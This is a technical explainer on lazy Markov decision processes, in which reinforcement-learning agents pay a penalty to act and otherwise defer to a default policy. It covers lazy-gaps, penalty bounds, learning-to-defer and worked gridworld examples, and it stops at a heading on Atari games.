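# Interpreting sequential decision-making agents by when they defer to a default

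## Sequential decisions, default behaviour and the meanings of deferral

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to take a series of actions that earn it reward. Researchers have used it to play Go and video games, steer robots and propose treatments for sepsis. The resulting agents are usually neural networks, whose behaviour is hard to follow. One way to make it easier is to sort the situations an agent meets into those where it makes its own choice and those where it *defers*, meaning that it leaves the choice to something simpler, such as a random move or a fixed routine. If an agent defers nearly everywhere and still performs well, its skill must lie in the few situations where it does not defer, so a person who wants to understand it can start there.

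### States, actions and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical model of step-by-step choice, and a very small example can show its parts. A robot stands on a strip of four squares, labelled A, B, C and G from left to right. A and B form a corridor, with walls above and below them and to the left of A. C is a bridge with water above and below, and G is the goal.

The squares are the *states*. A state must contain everything about the past that affects what happens next, which here is only the robot's position. The *actions* are left, right, up and down. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after each action. On this strip every move succeeds, except that a move into a wall leaves the robot where it was. The *reward* after each move is 1 for reaching G, −1 for falling into the water, and 0 otherwise. The run ends when the robot reaches G or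 falls into the water. A *discount factor*, γ, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward counts for 0.9 of its size if it comes one move later and 0.81 if it comes two moves later.

A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. The *value* of a state under a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect by following the policy from that state. The *action value*, or *Q-value*, is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action now and follows the policy afterwards. The best policy on the strip is to go right every time. Under this policy, C has value 1 because the next move reaches the goal. B has value 0.9 and A has value 0.81. The Q-value of going up from B is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because the robot bumps into the wall, earns nothing, and is still at B one step later. The other Q-values are calculated in the same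 way.

| Square | Right | Left | Up or down | Average of the four moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.81 | −1.00 | −0.05 |

The last column gives the robot's expected return if it makes one random move and acts optimally afterwards. The random move lowers the return by less than 0.1 in the corridor but by more than 1 on the bridge, because half of the possible moves there end in the water.

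### Why a trained policy is hard to read

The best policy for the strip is to go right at A, B and C. This list doesn't distinguish the bridge from the corridor, because a policy gives an action for every state in the same form, whether the agent's survival depends on the choice there or the choice makes no difference.

This does no harm with four squares, because anyone can see the water. But a policy for a video game uses a large neural network to turn a screen image into an action, and there are far too many possible screens to list. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, use the term "black box" for a formula that is too complicated for any person to understand or that its owner keeps secret. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, conjecture that only a small subset of the n decisions in a run of n steps does better than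 a simple default action would have done. Whether this is true depends on the task. It is true of the strip, but it would be false of a strip that was all bridge, because every decision there would matter.

Agents that learn Q-values hold something like an estimated version of the table above, but someone still has to choose what to compare the best move with. On the bridge, the best move beats the average of the four moves by more than ten times the corresponding margin in the corridor. But its lead over the second-best move, stepping back to B, is only 0.19, compared with a lead of 0.09 for the best move at B.

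The labelling approach fixes the comparison in advance by naming a *default policy*, the fixed behaviour that acts when the agent defers. A state where the agent picks its own action is a *control state*, and a state where the default acts is a *deferral state*. Nearly anything can serve as the default. In *Lazy-MDPs*, Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022) mention controllers, handcrafted policies and programs, and often use random action. They train the agent with a small penalty for each action it chooses itself. Pouget and colleagues mainly use "repeat the previous action". In both cases a deferral lasts one step, after which the agent decides again whether to defer, whereas an *option*, a sub-policy with its own rules for starting and stopping, can run for many steps.

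### Three grounds for deferring

An agent may defer on any of three quite different grounds, and the bridge square shows how far apart they are.

The robot may defer because the choice hardly matters. If the default is a random move, deferring does little harm in the corridor squares A and B but is too risky on the bridge at C, so A and B become deferral states and C a control state. Jacq and colleagues interpret deferral to a random default this way. They argue that, with a suitable penalty for taking control, deferral states are likely to be unimportant, since the agent is "content with acting randomly" there.

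The agent may also defer because the default already does the right thing. If the default is now to repeat the previous move, a robot that came to C from B will move right again and reach the goal. It can therefore defer on the bridge, the one place where a wrong move is fatal. Jacq and colleagues deliberately built a gridworld that works like this. A robot must cross three rivers by slippery bridges, and the default follows the best route everywhere except on the bridges, where it moves at random. The best policy takes control only on the bridges. It defers everywhere else because the default is optimal there, so a square on the bank is labelled as deferral no matter how bad a wrong step from it would be.

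An agent may instead defer because it is not competent. Suppose the robot learned on a dry bridge, the bridge is now icy, and a human operator is on call. The robot should hand over at C because C is dangerous and its policy is no longer reliable there. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) studies this kind of deferral. In its motivating case, a hospital receives a treatment policy that works well on average elsewhere, but the hospital's patients differ from those the policy was developed on, so somebody has to decide when a clinician should take over.

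The same label on the same square can therefore mean that the stakes are low, that the default is good, or that the agent can't handle the situation. A reader who takes "deferral" to mean "unimportant" will be badly wrong about the icy bridge. It helps to know whether a method penalises acting or deferring. Jacq and colleagues penalise acting, so the agent defers when the two options are otherwise equal and takes control only when it has a reason to. Joshi and colleagues penalise deferring, because a clinician's time is expensive, so their agent acts in a tie and defers only as an exception.

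Knowing who bears the consequences does not show whether the stakes are low or the default is good, and some of the literature does not try to separate the two. Pouget and colleagues count a decision as less important wherever the default action is a very good option. This groups a moment in a corridor when little is at stake with a bridge that the default happens to cross safely. That definition is sensible for finding out what the agent adds to the default, but it is a poor guide to where the danger lies. On the strip, repeating the analysis with a random default would distinguish the two cases, since A would remain a deferral state and C would not.

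### Classifiers that decline to answer

The idea that a machine may decline to decide is older than its use in reinforcement learning. A classifier is a program that assigns an item to one of several classes, and a classifier with a *reject option* may also give no answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the option to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for a refusal. If the classifier's best guess is right with probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so Chow's rule is that it should answer only when p is greater than 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it answers when it is more than 80 per cent sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability above this threshold is irrelevant, since 88 per cent and 96 per cent lead to the same decision.

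Chow's rule deals only with competence. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways a model can lack it. *Ambiguity rejection* is for inputs where the model cannot recover the right answer, for instance because two classes overlap, and more training data may not help. *Novelty rejection* is for inputs too unlike the training data, such as the icy bridge.

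A fixed penalty for refusing ignores who handles the case next. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced *learning to defer* to address this, and proved that the reject option is the special case in which the next decision-maker has the same loss on every example. In their example, a melanoma detector is very inaccurate on unpigmented melanomas. Chow's rule would send all of these to the doctor, but if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the detector should answer despite its uncertainty. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule for the case where all errors count equally, which is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess. For example, a classifier that is 70 per cent sure would refuse under Chow's rule with c = 0.2, but under Mozannar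 and Sontag's rule it should answer if the expert gets only 60 per cent of such cases right.

Later work covers several experts at once and time series whose behaviour drifts, as the bibliography of *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) shows. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), the expert may be a person or another model, each consultation can carry a fee, and the system learns from feedback over successive rounds. For agents too, a deferral label depends on both the agent and whoever takes over, so changing the stand-in can change the label even when the agent stays the same.

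### What changes when decisions come in sequence

Mozannar and Sontag assume that examples arrive independently, so passing one chest X-ray to a radiologist has no effect on which X-ray comes next. In an MDP, whoever acts now helps determine the next state.

In the strip, a single random move at A lowers the value of starting there by about 0.06. If the robot moves at random whenever it is in A or B, and chooses its own moves only at C, it takes 12 steps on average to reach the bridge instead of 2, and the value of starting at A falls from 0.81 to about 0.40. Each deferral lowers the value only slightly if the robot plays well afterwards, but together they halve it. A claim that the choice hardly matters at one step therefore assumes some behaviour at every later step, and that behaviour may include more deferring.

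Joshi and colleagues built their method around this dependence. They call the one-shot rules myopic, because handing over too late may allow irreversible harm, while handing over too early burdens the clinician. At each time step, their method compares a future in which the clinician acts now with one in which the learned policy acts now and any handover waits at least one step. Both futures include the handovers that the rule would make later. The method defers if the first future, less a penalty c, is better with a probability above a chosen threshold. To estimate that probability, it draws many plausible models of how patients respond to treatment, each consistent with the hospital's records, and calculates the share in which deferring is better. It works backwards from the last step, settling later handovers before earlier ones.

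Such a rule can hand over control before anything has gone wrong, if the learned policy is leading towards a problem. This makes the label harder to interpret, because a state may receive it for a danger several steps ahead, even when nothing in the state itself indicates that danger.

### When and why, and where the labels come from

A label shows when the agent decides but not why. Jacq and colleagues explicitly distinguish their kind of interpretability from explanation, which would answer "why" questions about the agent's behaviour or the importance of an action. On the strip, C is labelled, but the observer has to infer from the map that water is the reason. The label would be the same if the robot went right at C only because it had learned to walk towards a coloured tile.

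*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they try to explain: the agent's whole policy, one sequence of events, or one action in one situation. Deferral labels, like summaries made of critical states, belong in the first group. Explaining a single action, such as why a robot just turned left, requires a different tool.

Saulières also separates *intrinsic* explanations, which come from a policy that is interpretable by design, from *post-hoc* ones, which are produced after training. Deferral labels can be obtained either way. Jacq and colleagues include deferral among the agent's actions during training, so the labels record what the agent actually does. However, this produces a different agent from the one ordinary training would have produced, and its policy is only partly interpretable, because an opaque neural network still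 picks the action in the control states.

Pouget and colleagues start from a trained agent, replace some of its decisions with the default action, and estimate from many altered runs which replacements do harm. This works even if nobody can look inside the agent, but the labels are estimates and may be mistaken. Rudin and colleagues distrust explanations made after the fact. They cite COMPAS, a secret formula that influences bail, parole and sentencing decisions across the United States. They say that the news organisation ProPublica found that race was important in an approximation to COMPAS and wrongly assumed that it was important in COMPAS too. Labels from altered runs are less prone to that error because the runs use the agent itself rather than an approximation. However, the labels describe the agent combined with a default that was not part of its training, and the altered runs can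 pass through states that the agent would seldom reach by itself.

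## The lazy Markov decision process: paying to take control

In 2022, Jacq and colleagues presented the *lazy Markov decision process*, or lazy-MDP, a model of a task in which the agent can defer to a default policy, at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. They take an MDP with a finite list of actions, add one action that lets the default policy choose, and subtract a small control penalty, η, from the agent's reward each time it uses any other action. An agent that maximises its reward after penalties takes control only where doing so gains it more than η.

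### One extra action and a fee on the rest

A lazy-MDP consists of the original or *base* MDP, an extra *lazy action*, a default policy, and η. It keeps the base MDP's states, discount factor and starting point, but its rewards and transitions depend on whether the agent acts or defers.

| The agent's choice in state s | Reward | Chance that the next state is s′ |
|---|---|---|
| Its own action a | r(s, a) − η | P(s′ given s and a) |
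| The lazy action | Average of r(s, a) over the default's actions | Average of P(s′ given s and a) over the default's actions |

Both averages weight each action by the probability that the default policy gives it. A programmer can avoid computing them by putting a small piece of code between the agent and its environment. When the agent picks the lazy action, the code draws an action from the default policy, carries it out and returns the reward unchanged. When the agent picks its own action, the code carries it out and subtracts η from the reward.

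An agent that takes control incurs the same penalty, η, whatever action it chooses, even the one the default would have taken. So when the default always makes one particular move, the agent never gains by taking control to make that move itself. Deferring carries no penalty, however often the agent does it.

The definition also requires the default to be a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. Moving at random qualifies, but repeating the previous action qualifies only if the state includes that action. Otherwise, the effect of the lazy action would depend on the previous action as well as the current state, and the model would no longer be an MDP. On the strip with the bridge, including the previous action would mean splitting square C into separate states, such as "C, reached from the left".

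### Keeping task reward and penalties apart

An agent in a lazy-MDP collects two sums at once, the reward from the task and the fees. Someone who wants to know how well it does the task needs the first sum alone. Jacq and colleagues separate them by asking what the agent looks like from outside. Its chance of performing action a in state s is

π(a | s) = π₊(a | s) + π₊(lazy | s) × d(a | s)

where π₊ is the agent's policy in the lazy-MDP and d is the default policy. The first term covers the times when the agent picks a for itself, and the second covers the times when it defers and the default happens to pick a. The combined policy π contains no lazy action, so it can run in the base MDP, where it moves through the states exactly as π₊ does in the lazy one.

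The value of a state in the lazy-MDP then splits into two parts:

V₊(s) = V(s) + C(s)

V(s) is the ordinary task value of π in the base MDP, and C(s), which is never positive when η is positive, is the expected discounted total of the fees. C obeys a recursion of the same kind as any value function:

C(s) = −η × (probability of taking control in s) + γ × (expected C of the next state)

The split holds because the fees are subtracted from the reward, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. An agent that never defers in a task that never ends incurs the fee η at every step, for a discounted total of η/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, this total is 1, which equals the reward for crossing the strip.

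The formula for π also shows that the labels belong to π₊ rather than π. Two agents can have the same π but different labels, for example when one defers to a good default and the other takes control to make the same moves. Someone who watches only the moves cannot tell the two agents apart, so using the labels requires a record of when the agent picked the lazy action.

### The lazy-gap and the rule for taking control

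To decide whether to pay, the agent has to compare its best action with what the default would do. Let Q(s, a) be the value, in the lazy-MDP, of taking action a oneself in state s, paying η for it, and following the lazy policy from then on. Jacq and colleagues define the *lazy-gap* as

G(s) = (highest Q(s, a) over all actions) − (average of Q(s, a) over the default's actions)

The rule for taking control follows in two steps. Taking control is worth the highest Q(s, a). Deferring is worth the average of Q(s, a) *plus η*, because each Q in that average includes a fee for the present step, and an agent that defers doesn't pay it. So control is better when

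highest Q > average Q + η

which is the same as G(s) > η. If G(s) is at most η, the agent should defer. At exactly η the two choices are equally good, and Jacq and colleagues break the tie in favour of deferring.

This comparison gives the better choice for one step under the Q-values of any lazy policy. If the Q-values are those of the optimal lazy policy, following the comparison in every state is optimal, by the standard result that an agent plays optimally if it always picks an action with the highest optimal value. The optimal agent therefore doesn't need to mix acting and deferring in the same state, so each state gets a single label, either "act" or "defer".

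Corollary 1 in the extended version of the paper contains a misprint that reverses the inequality. It states that the lazy action has positive probability if and only if the gap exceeds η, but according to Property 3, its proof and the surrounding text, the agent defers when the gap is η or less.

### A worked example with three states

A small example illustrates the rule. The discount factor is 0.9, and the default picks each action with equal probability. The agent starts at A, where left and right both lead to a fork, F, with no reward. At F, left ends the run with a reward of 0.4, and right leads to B with no reward. At B, right gives a reward of 1 and left gives 0, and both end the run. In the base MDP, the best plan is to go right at F and again at B.

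The two actions in A have the same result, so A's lazy-gap is 0 and the agent defers there at any positive η.

At B, going right is worth 1 − η and going left is worth −η. Their average is 0.5 − η, so the gap between going right and the average is 0.5 whatever the fee. The agent takes control at B as long as η is below 0.5, and B is then worth 1 − η.

F takes more work, because its value depends on what happens at B. For η below 0.5:

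- Going left is worth 0.4 − η.
- Going right is worth −η + 0.9 × (1 − η), which is 0.9 − 1.9η.

Right is the better of the two throughout this range. With two equally likely actions the gap is half the difference between them:

G(F) = (0.9 − 1.9η − 0.4 + η) / 2 = 0.25 − 0.45η

The agent takes control at F when 0.25 − 0.45η > η, that is, when η is below 0.25/1.45, or about 0.172. As the fee η rises, the agent stops taking control first at F and then, when η reaches 0.5, at B.

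| η | Lazy-gap at A | Lazy-gap at F | Lazy-gap at B | Control states | Task value from F | Expected fees from F | Value after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.205 | 0.5 | F and B | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.5 | B | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.5 | none | 0.425 | 0 | 0.425 |

In the row for η = 0.2, an agent that took control at F would earn 0.90 from the task, minus a fee of 0.2 immediately and another 0.2 one step later (0.18 after discounting), which leaves 0.52. An agent that defers at F earns 0.65 on average and incurs a fee only when chance takes it to B, which leaves 0.56. Deferring is therefore better once fees are counted, but it gives up more than a quarter of the task reward available from F. The deferral label at F does not mean that the choice there makes little difference to the task.

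### Why the label in one state depends on the others

The lazy-gap at F contains the term −0.45η because going right at F leads to B, where the agent will incur the fee for control again, and this makes going right less attractive. If control at B were free, the gap at F would be a constant 0.25, and the agent would keep control at F until η reached 0.25. An ordinary agent's Q-values also give a gap of 0.25 at F, because they leave out the fees. At η = 0.2, using those Q-values to mark every state with a gap above 0.2 would therefore mark F, even though the optimal lazy agent defers there.

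Changing the default at B shows the same dependence. Suppose that η is still 0.2 and that the default now always goes right at B but remains random at F. The agent can defer at B and collect the full reward of 1 without a fee. The gap at F rises to 0.25, so F becomes a control state and B a deferral state. F's label has changed even though its actions, their results and the default's behaviour there are all the same as before.

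Future fees can also enlarge a lazy-gap. On the strip with the bridge, the optimal robot takes control on all three squares when η = 0.1. The lazy-gaps at A and B are about 0.12 and 0.17, above the fee, even though a single random move followed by the best play lowers the robot's return by only 0.06 at A and 0.09 at B. A random move at A leaves the robot at A three times out of four, with three paid moves still ahead instead of the two that would remain after a move to the right. At η = 0.3 the robot defers at A and B and pays only on the bridge.

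So the lazy-gap partly solves the problem that many harmless deferrals can add up to a large loss. It measures the loss from a deferral by assuming that the agent will continue to follow its own policy, including when it defers, rather than play perfectly afterwards. But this means the gap no longer describes a single decision. To explain why the agent defers at F, a person has to know what the agent does at B and what penalty it incurs there.

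### Why ordinary learning algorithms still work

A lazy-MDP is an MDP with one more action and a different reward, so a standard algorithm can learn in it unmodified. The agent treats the lazy action like any other. If it defers at F many times, it will sometimes receive 0.4 and sometimes move to B, and its estimate for the lazy action will settle at the average of the two outcomes.

Jacq and colleagues prove the slightly stronger result that the agent can store values for its own actions only. It can compute the value of deferring when needed by averaging those values over the default's actions and adding η. The update sets the value of each action a in state s to the immediate reward minus η, plus γ times the value of the next state. A state's value is the larger of the best value among the agent's own actions and the value of deferring.

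They show that this update is a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two tables of values closer together. Suppose two tables differ by at most D in every entry. In any state, their best values and their averages then also differ by at most D. Adding η to both averages doesn't change the difference between them, so the larger of the best value and the adjusted average also differs by at most D. The update multiplies this larger number by γ and adds the same reward and fee in both tables, so the new tables differ by at most γD. With γ = 0.9, each round removes at least a tenth of the largest remaining difference, and 22 rounds remove more than 90 per cent of the original difference. The update therefore leaves only one table unchanged. Repeated updates approach this table from any starting point, and it holds the optimal values.

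In the three-state example the process finishes after three rounds. With η = 0.2 and a table that starts at zero, the values of the agent's own actions develop like this:

| Round | B, right | B, left | F, right | F, left | A, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.02 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

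After the first round, left appears to be the best action at F because the reward at B has not yet reached F. The second round corrects this and brings the lazy-gap at F to its final value of 0.16. The third round carries the result back to A.

*Timing is Everything*, also from 2022, studies agents whose actions are costly and limited by a budget. It likewise uses the larger of two values in its update and splits its proof into cases according to which value is larger.

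These updates require the transition probabilities. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from experience alone, converges to the same table if it keeps trying every action in every state and reduces the size of its corrections at a suitable rate. This guarantee does not extend to agents that store their values in a neural network, where correcting the value of one state also changes the values of others. Jacq and colleagues used such a network for their video-game experiments. The labels then depend on the network's estimate of the lazy-gap, so a small error can reverse a label when the true gap is close to η.

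### How a flat fee differs from other pulls towards a default

Researchers had other ways to hold an agent near some reference behaviour before the lazy-MDP, but none of them sorts states into two groups. *Entropy regularisation*, for example, gives the agent a bonus in every state for being unpredictable. In the three-state example, a bonus with a weight of 0.5 would lead the agent to go right with probability 0.88 at B and 0.75 at F, and to choose at random in A. These probabilities rank the states sensibly, but someone would still have to pick the cut-off between "decides" and "does not decide". A lazy agent with the random default needs no cut-off, because in each state it either picks its action or leaves it entirely to chance.

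*Residual learning* starts from an existing controller and learns a correction to add to its output. As Jacq and colleagues point out, this works only where the sum of two actions is also an action, as with the force on a motor. In a game with a list of moves, adding "left" to "up" is meaningless. A correction can also be tiny without being zero, so residual learning has no equivalent of the lazy action.

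In a third approach, exploration-conscious reinforcement learning, the agent learns to do as well as it can given that a fixed base policy will sometimes act in its place, with the same probability in every state. Jacq and colleagues instead let the agent choose which of the two policies acts in each state, and these choices produce the labels.

### Continuous actions, tuned penalties and learned defaults

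Jacq and colleagues used discrete actions for simplicity. They suggested that continuous control, where an action is a quantity such as a steering angle, could use two *actors*, networks that output actions, and a *critic* for each to estimate values. One actor would be the default and the other would learn. The definition of the lazy-gap still applies, since an agent can compare the value of its best action with the default's average value. But the agent can no longer find the best action by checking every option, and if an actor outputs a worse action, the gap will look too small.

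The closest work from 2025 and 2026 sets up its own models rather than building on the lazy-MDP. *TARC* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2025) handles continuous actions on real robots. Its policy outputs an action and the number of steps to hold it, and each new decision carries a fixed penalty c. The user can set c by hand, as with η, or set a budget for how often the policy may decide, in which case training raises c while the policy exceeds the budget and lowers it while the policy stays below. In simulation, a four-legged robot's decision rate stayed within 5 per cent of the budget on average. The robot did as well as one that decided at every step when its budget was 60 per cent of steps or more, and worse when the budget was 30 or 40 per cent.

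Jacq and colleagues left the automatic choice of η to later work. A budget of this kind is a plausible way to make that choice, since "decide in at most a tenth of states" is easier to understand than "η = 0.05". However, in *TARC* the agent repeats its own last action between decisions. Jacq and colleagues had already criticised an earlier method of this type because an agent that repeats its own action never hands control to an independent policy, so the method does not identify the states where the agent's decisions have a strong effect. When Sukhija and colleagues pushed their standing robot, it went from deciding about 17 times a second to 50. This shows when the robot needed fresh decisions, but not how it would have fared without any.

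*Let it Cook* (Watson, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) uses no penalty for taking control. It studies agents that can wait, for example while soup cooks. The agent first maximises its task reward and only then, among equally good policies, minimises the number of decisions it makes. In some tasks it waited more than half the time without doing worse. The more familiar method of adding the two aims together with a weight achieved nearly the same results, but only after a search for the right weight in each environment. Ranking the aims strictly avoids this search, though it requires a small tolerance so that errors in the estimated values do not rule out a harmless wait.

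In the three-state example with the random default, an agent following a strict ranking would defer only at A, because that is the only state where deferring loses no task reward. A lazy agent with a very small η does the same. Under a strict ranking, the agent would never give up task reward to save on fees, whereas the lazy agent does so at F when η = 0.2. A strict ranking also doesn't distinguish F from B. A lazy-MDP does, because the agent stops taking control at F at a lower fee than at B.

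Unlike the lazy-MDP, Watson and colleagues' method penalizes every decision, including the decision to wait, so an agent does better to commit to one wait of 15 steps than to three waits of 5. The agent observes nothing during a wait, which saves computing and sensing, something the lazy-MDP does not try to do. However, the states it passes through while waiting get no label of their own. Watson and colleagues can also add their method to a finished policy. The learner then chooses only between letting that policy act and waiting for some number of steps, so it learns when to act without learning what to do.

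A system where a large language model tutors a student uses a threshold like the lazy agent's. In *DICE* (2026), the tutor steps in only if the log-probability that the model gives to its best intervention exceeds that of staying silent by more than a margin λ. If λ is 0.69, the intervention has to be about twice as probable as silence. This rule has the same form as G(s) > η, with silence as the default, but it compares how strongly the model favours each option, whereas the lazy-gap is an amount of future reward. The model could give a very high probability to correcting a trivial slip, but roughly equal probabilities to addressing a serious misunderstanding and staying silent. The tutor would then correct the slip and leave the misunderstanding alone.

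None of these systems learns a separate default policy alongside the agent. Doing so would be awkward in a lazy-MDP because the rewards and transitions of the lazy action depend on the default, so each change to the default changes the MDP that the agent is trying to solve. The updates still contract for any fixed default, but the values they converge toward shift as the default changes. If the default learns to maximize task reward, the labels can also become useless. Once it plays perfectly, every lazy-gap is zero and the agent defers everywhere, so the labels no longer distinguish between states. A learned default would therefore have to be kept deliberately worse than the agent, for instance by using a much smaller network or giving it less of the state as input.

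## How the penalty and the default policy decide which states are marked

The labels in a lazy-MDP depend on the control penalty η and the default policy, both of which a person chooses before training. A bad choice can give every state the same label or produce labels that don't mean what a reader would expect.

### The range of useful penalties

If η is very small, the agent may take control everywhere, and if it is very large, the agent defers everywhere. Jacq and colleagues give a formula for each end of the range. The upper bound is

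η_max = the largest value, over all states, of (highest Q_d(s, a) − average Q_d(s, a) over the default's actions)

where Q_d(s, a) is the value, in the base MDP, of taking action a once and leaving everything afterwards to the default. This bound needs only the default's Q-values, because an agent that always defers incurs no fees and does exactly as well as the default. It remains to check whether a single decision of its own, followed by permanent deferral, would gain more than η in any state. If not, deferring everywhere is optimal.

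On the strip with the bridge, a robot that moves at random from C has an expected return of about −0.29, since it will probably fall into the water. Moving right earns 1, so the gap at C is 1.29. The gaps at A and B are below 0.1, so η_max is 1.29.

The lower bound is harder to find, because an agent that never defers pays at every step and its choices affect how many steps remain. Let Q* be the Q-values of the best policy in the base MDP. Let Z(s, a) be the expected discounted number of steps until the run ends if the agent takes action a and then follows that policy, and let Z(s) be the same number when its first action is also the best one. Taking action a is then worth Q*(s, a) − ηZ(s, a), and the agent prefers control to deferral when

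(highest Q* − average Q*) − η × (Z(s) − average Z) > η

with both averages taken over the default's actions. Solving for η gives the penalty at which deferring becomes worthwhile in that state, and the lower bound is the smallest such penalty:

η_min = the smallest value, over all states, of (highest Q* − average Q*) / (1 + Z(s) − average Z)

On the strip, the smallest value is at A. One random move there lowers the return by 0.061 and adds about 0.55 of a discounted step to the run. Deferring therefore avoids one penalty now but adds about 0.55 of a penalty later, a net reduction of 0.453 penalties. The bound is 0.061/0.453, or about 0.134. When the penalty is below this bound, the robot takes control on all three squares.

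The lower bound is zero if any state offers a choice that makes no difference, or if the default is already optimal in any state. Both conditions are common, so in a large task the formula will often show only that η must be positive. The upper bound depends on the single state where one decision improves most on the default. Neither bound shows which values between them work well.

### Estimating the bounds, and a gap in the proof

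To estimate η_max, Jacq and colleagues suggest learning the default's Q-values with SARSA, which estimates the values of whatever policy is acting. The estimate is the largest gap among the known states, or among those met in sample runs. A random default may seldom reach the most critical states, and the estimate will be too low if it misses them.

The lower bound requires the best policy's Q-values, which nobody knows before solving the task. Jacq and colleagues propose approximating them with Q-learning or, if the transition probabilities are known, with value iteration, which repeats the kind of update described earlier until the values settle. The same procedure with every reward replaced by 1 approximates Z. This amounts to training an ordinary agent first. In the extended version of their paper, they checked both formulas in two gridworlds, each with a random default and with a default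 that always takes the second-best action. The agent never deferred below the lower bound and always deferred above the upper one.

The proof of the lower bound assumes that an agent that never defers follows the best policy of the base MDP. But a penalty on every step also favors finishing early, which can make the formula fail, as a small counterexample (not from the paper) shows. In an undiscounted task with a random default, one action at the starting state U ends the run with a reward of 1.1, and the other leads to F. At F, the agent can end the run with a reward of 0.95, end it with 0, or continue to a final choice between 1 and 0. The formula gives a lower bound of 0.21.

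Yet at η = 0.18 the agent defers at U. Acting there is worth 1.1 − 0.18 = 0.92. If the agent defers and reaches F, it takes the quick exit, worth 0.95 − 0.18 = 0.77. Deferring is therefore worth the average of 1.1 and 0.77, or 0.935. The formula assumes that the agent would continue from F to the last choice, incur the penalty twice and end with 0.64. The lower bound is therefore reliable only where the penalties do not change the agent's preferred route. The upper bound does not have this problem, because it describes an agent that incurs no penalty.

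### What each default makes the labels mean

The default decides what the agent's best action has to beat, so a change of default changes what a control state means.

| Default | What a control state means | What a deferral state means |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | Choosing well beats choosing blindly by more than η | A random move costs at most η |
| Mostly optimal, sometimes random | Even occasional slips cost more than η | Slips are cheap or too rare to matter |
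| Half-trained agent | Further training found something worth more than η | The older agent is good enough, or the choice matters little |
| Hand-written controller | The rules fall short here by more than η | The rules are good enough, or the choice matters little |

In every row, these gains and costs include the effect on later fees.

Jacq and colleagues recommend uniform random action as the simplest default, since it requires no knowledge of the task. It is not fully neutral, because it depends on the list of actions. At state B in the earlier three-state example, going right earns 1 and going left earns 0, so a random choice earns 0.5 on average and the gap is 0.5. Adding a second action that also moves the agent right raises the random average to 2/3 and reduces the gap to 1/3. With η = 0.4, this changes B from a control state to a deferral state, although the task is the same.

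If the default plays the best action except for a random move one time in ten, the lazy-gap is a tenth of the gap between the best action and a random one. On the strip with η = 0.05, the lazy-gap is about 0.1 on the bridge and below 0.01 in the corridor, so the robot takes control only on the bridge. Jacq and colleagues argue that control states are likely to be important under this default, because acting almost optimally is not good enough there. Under a random default, they instead treat the deferral states as likely to be unimportant.

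With a half-trained agent as the default, the labels show what later training added. If the older agent had already learned to avoid a fatal mistake, the newer one can defer when that danger arises, and the labels won't mark the skill as important. The older agent is also usually a neural network, so deferring passes the decision from one opaque policy to another. A hand-written controller is easier to interpret because a person can read the rule it follows in the deferral states and needs to study the network only where it overrides that rule.

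### A cliff edge that the agent leaves to the default

Suppose a robot stands at the edge of a cliff. Stepping forward takes it to safety for a reward of 1, and stepping sideways sends it over the edge for a reward of −100. Either step ends the run. If the default policy steps sideways with probability p, its average reward is 1 − 101p, so the lazy-gap is 101p. With η = 0.5, the labels are as follows.

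| Default's chance of stepping off | Lazy-gap | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Deferral |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.101 | Deferral |
| 1 in 100 | 1.01 | Control |
| 1 in 2 (random) | 50.5 | Control |

A wrong step is equally fatal in every row. The deferral label means only that the default's chance of a wrong step, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is at most η. Here that means a chance of about 1 in 200 or less.

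### Gridworld experiments

In *Rivers and Bridges*, the gridworld described earlier, the default is unreliable only on the bridges, and the agent takes control only there. Jacq and colleagues set the reward at −100 for falling into the water and 1 for reaching the goal. They report the same labels at every positive penalty up to η_max, because the lazy-gap was zero everywhere off the bridges. The experiment confirms that the method can find where a default is unreliable. But because the designers chose to make the default unreliable on the bridges, the experiment does not show whether the method would find danger without that design choice.

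*Key-Door-Treasure* is a harder test, because its default is random everywhere. The agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a treasure, in that order, and only the treasure earns a reward. Jacq and colleagues solved the task by value iteration at penalties of 0.008, 0.02 and 0.05. As the penalty rose, the agent took control in fewer states. At the highest penalty, it took control mainly in the passages between rooms and on the squares near the treasure.

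The passages are plausibly key decisions, since a random walker would take a long time to get through a narrow opening. The squares near the treasure may instead stay marked because the agent will incur few further penalties from there. In an undiscounted chain of ten binary choices with a random default, where the reward is 1 if every choice is correct and 0 otherwise, all ten choices are equally necessary. Yet a choice with j further choices after it remains a control state only while the penalty η is below 1/(j + 2). This threshold is about 0.09 for the first choice and 0.5 for the last, because the penalties still to come reduce the value of getting an early choice right.

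### Frames from Breakout, Ms Pacman and Bowling

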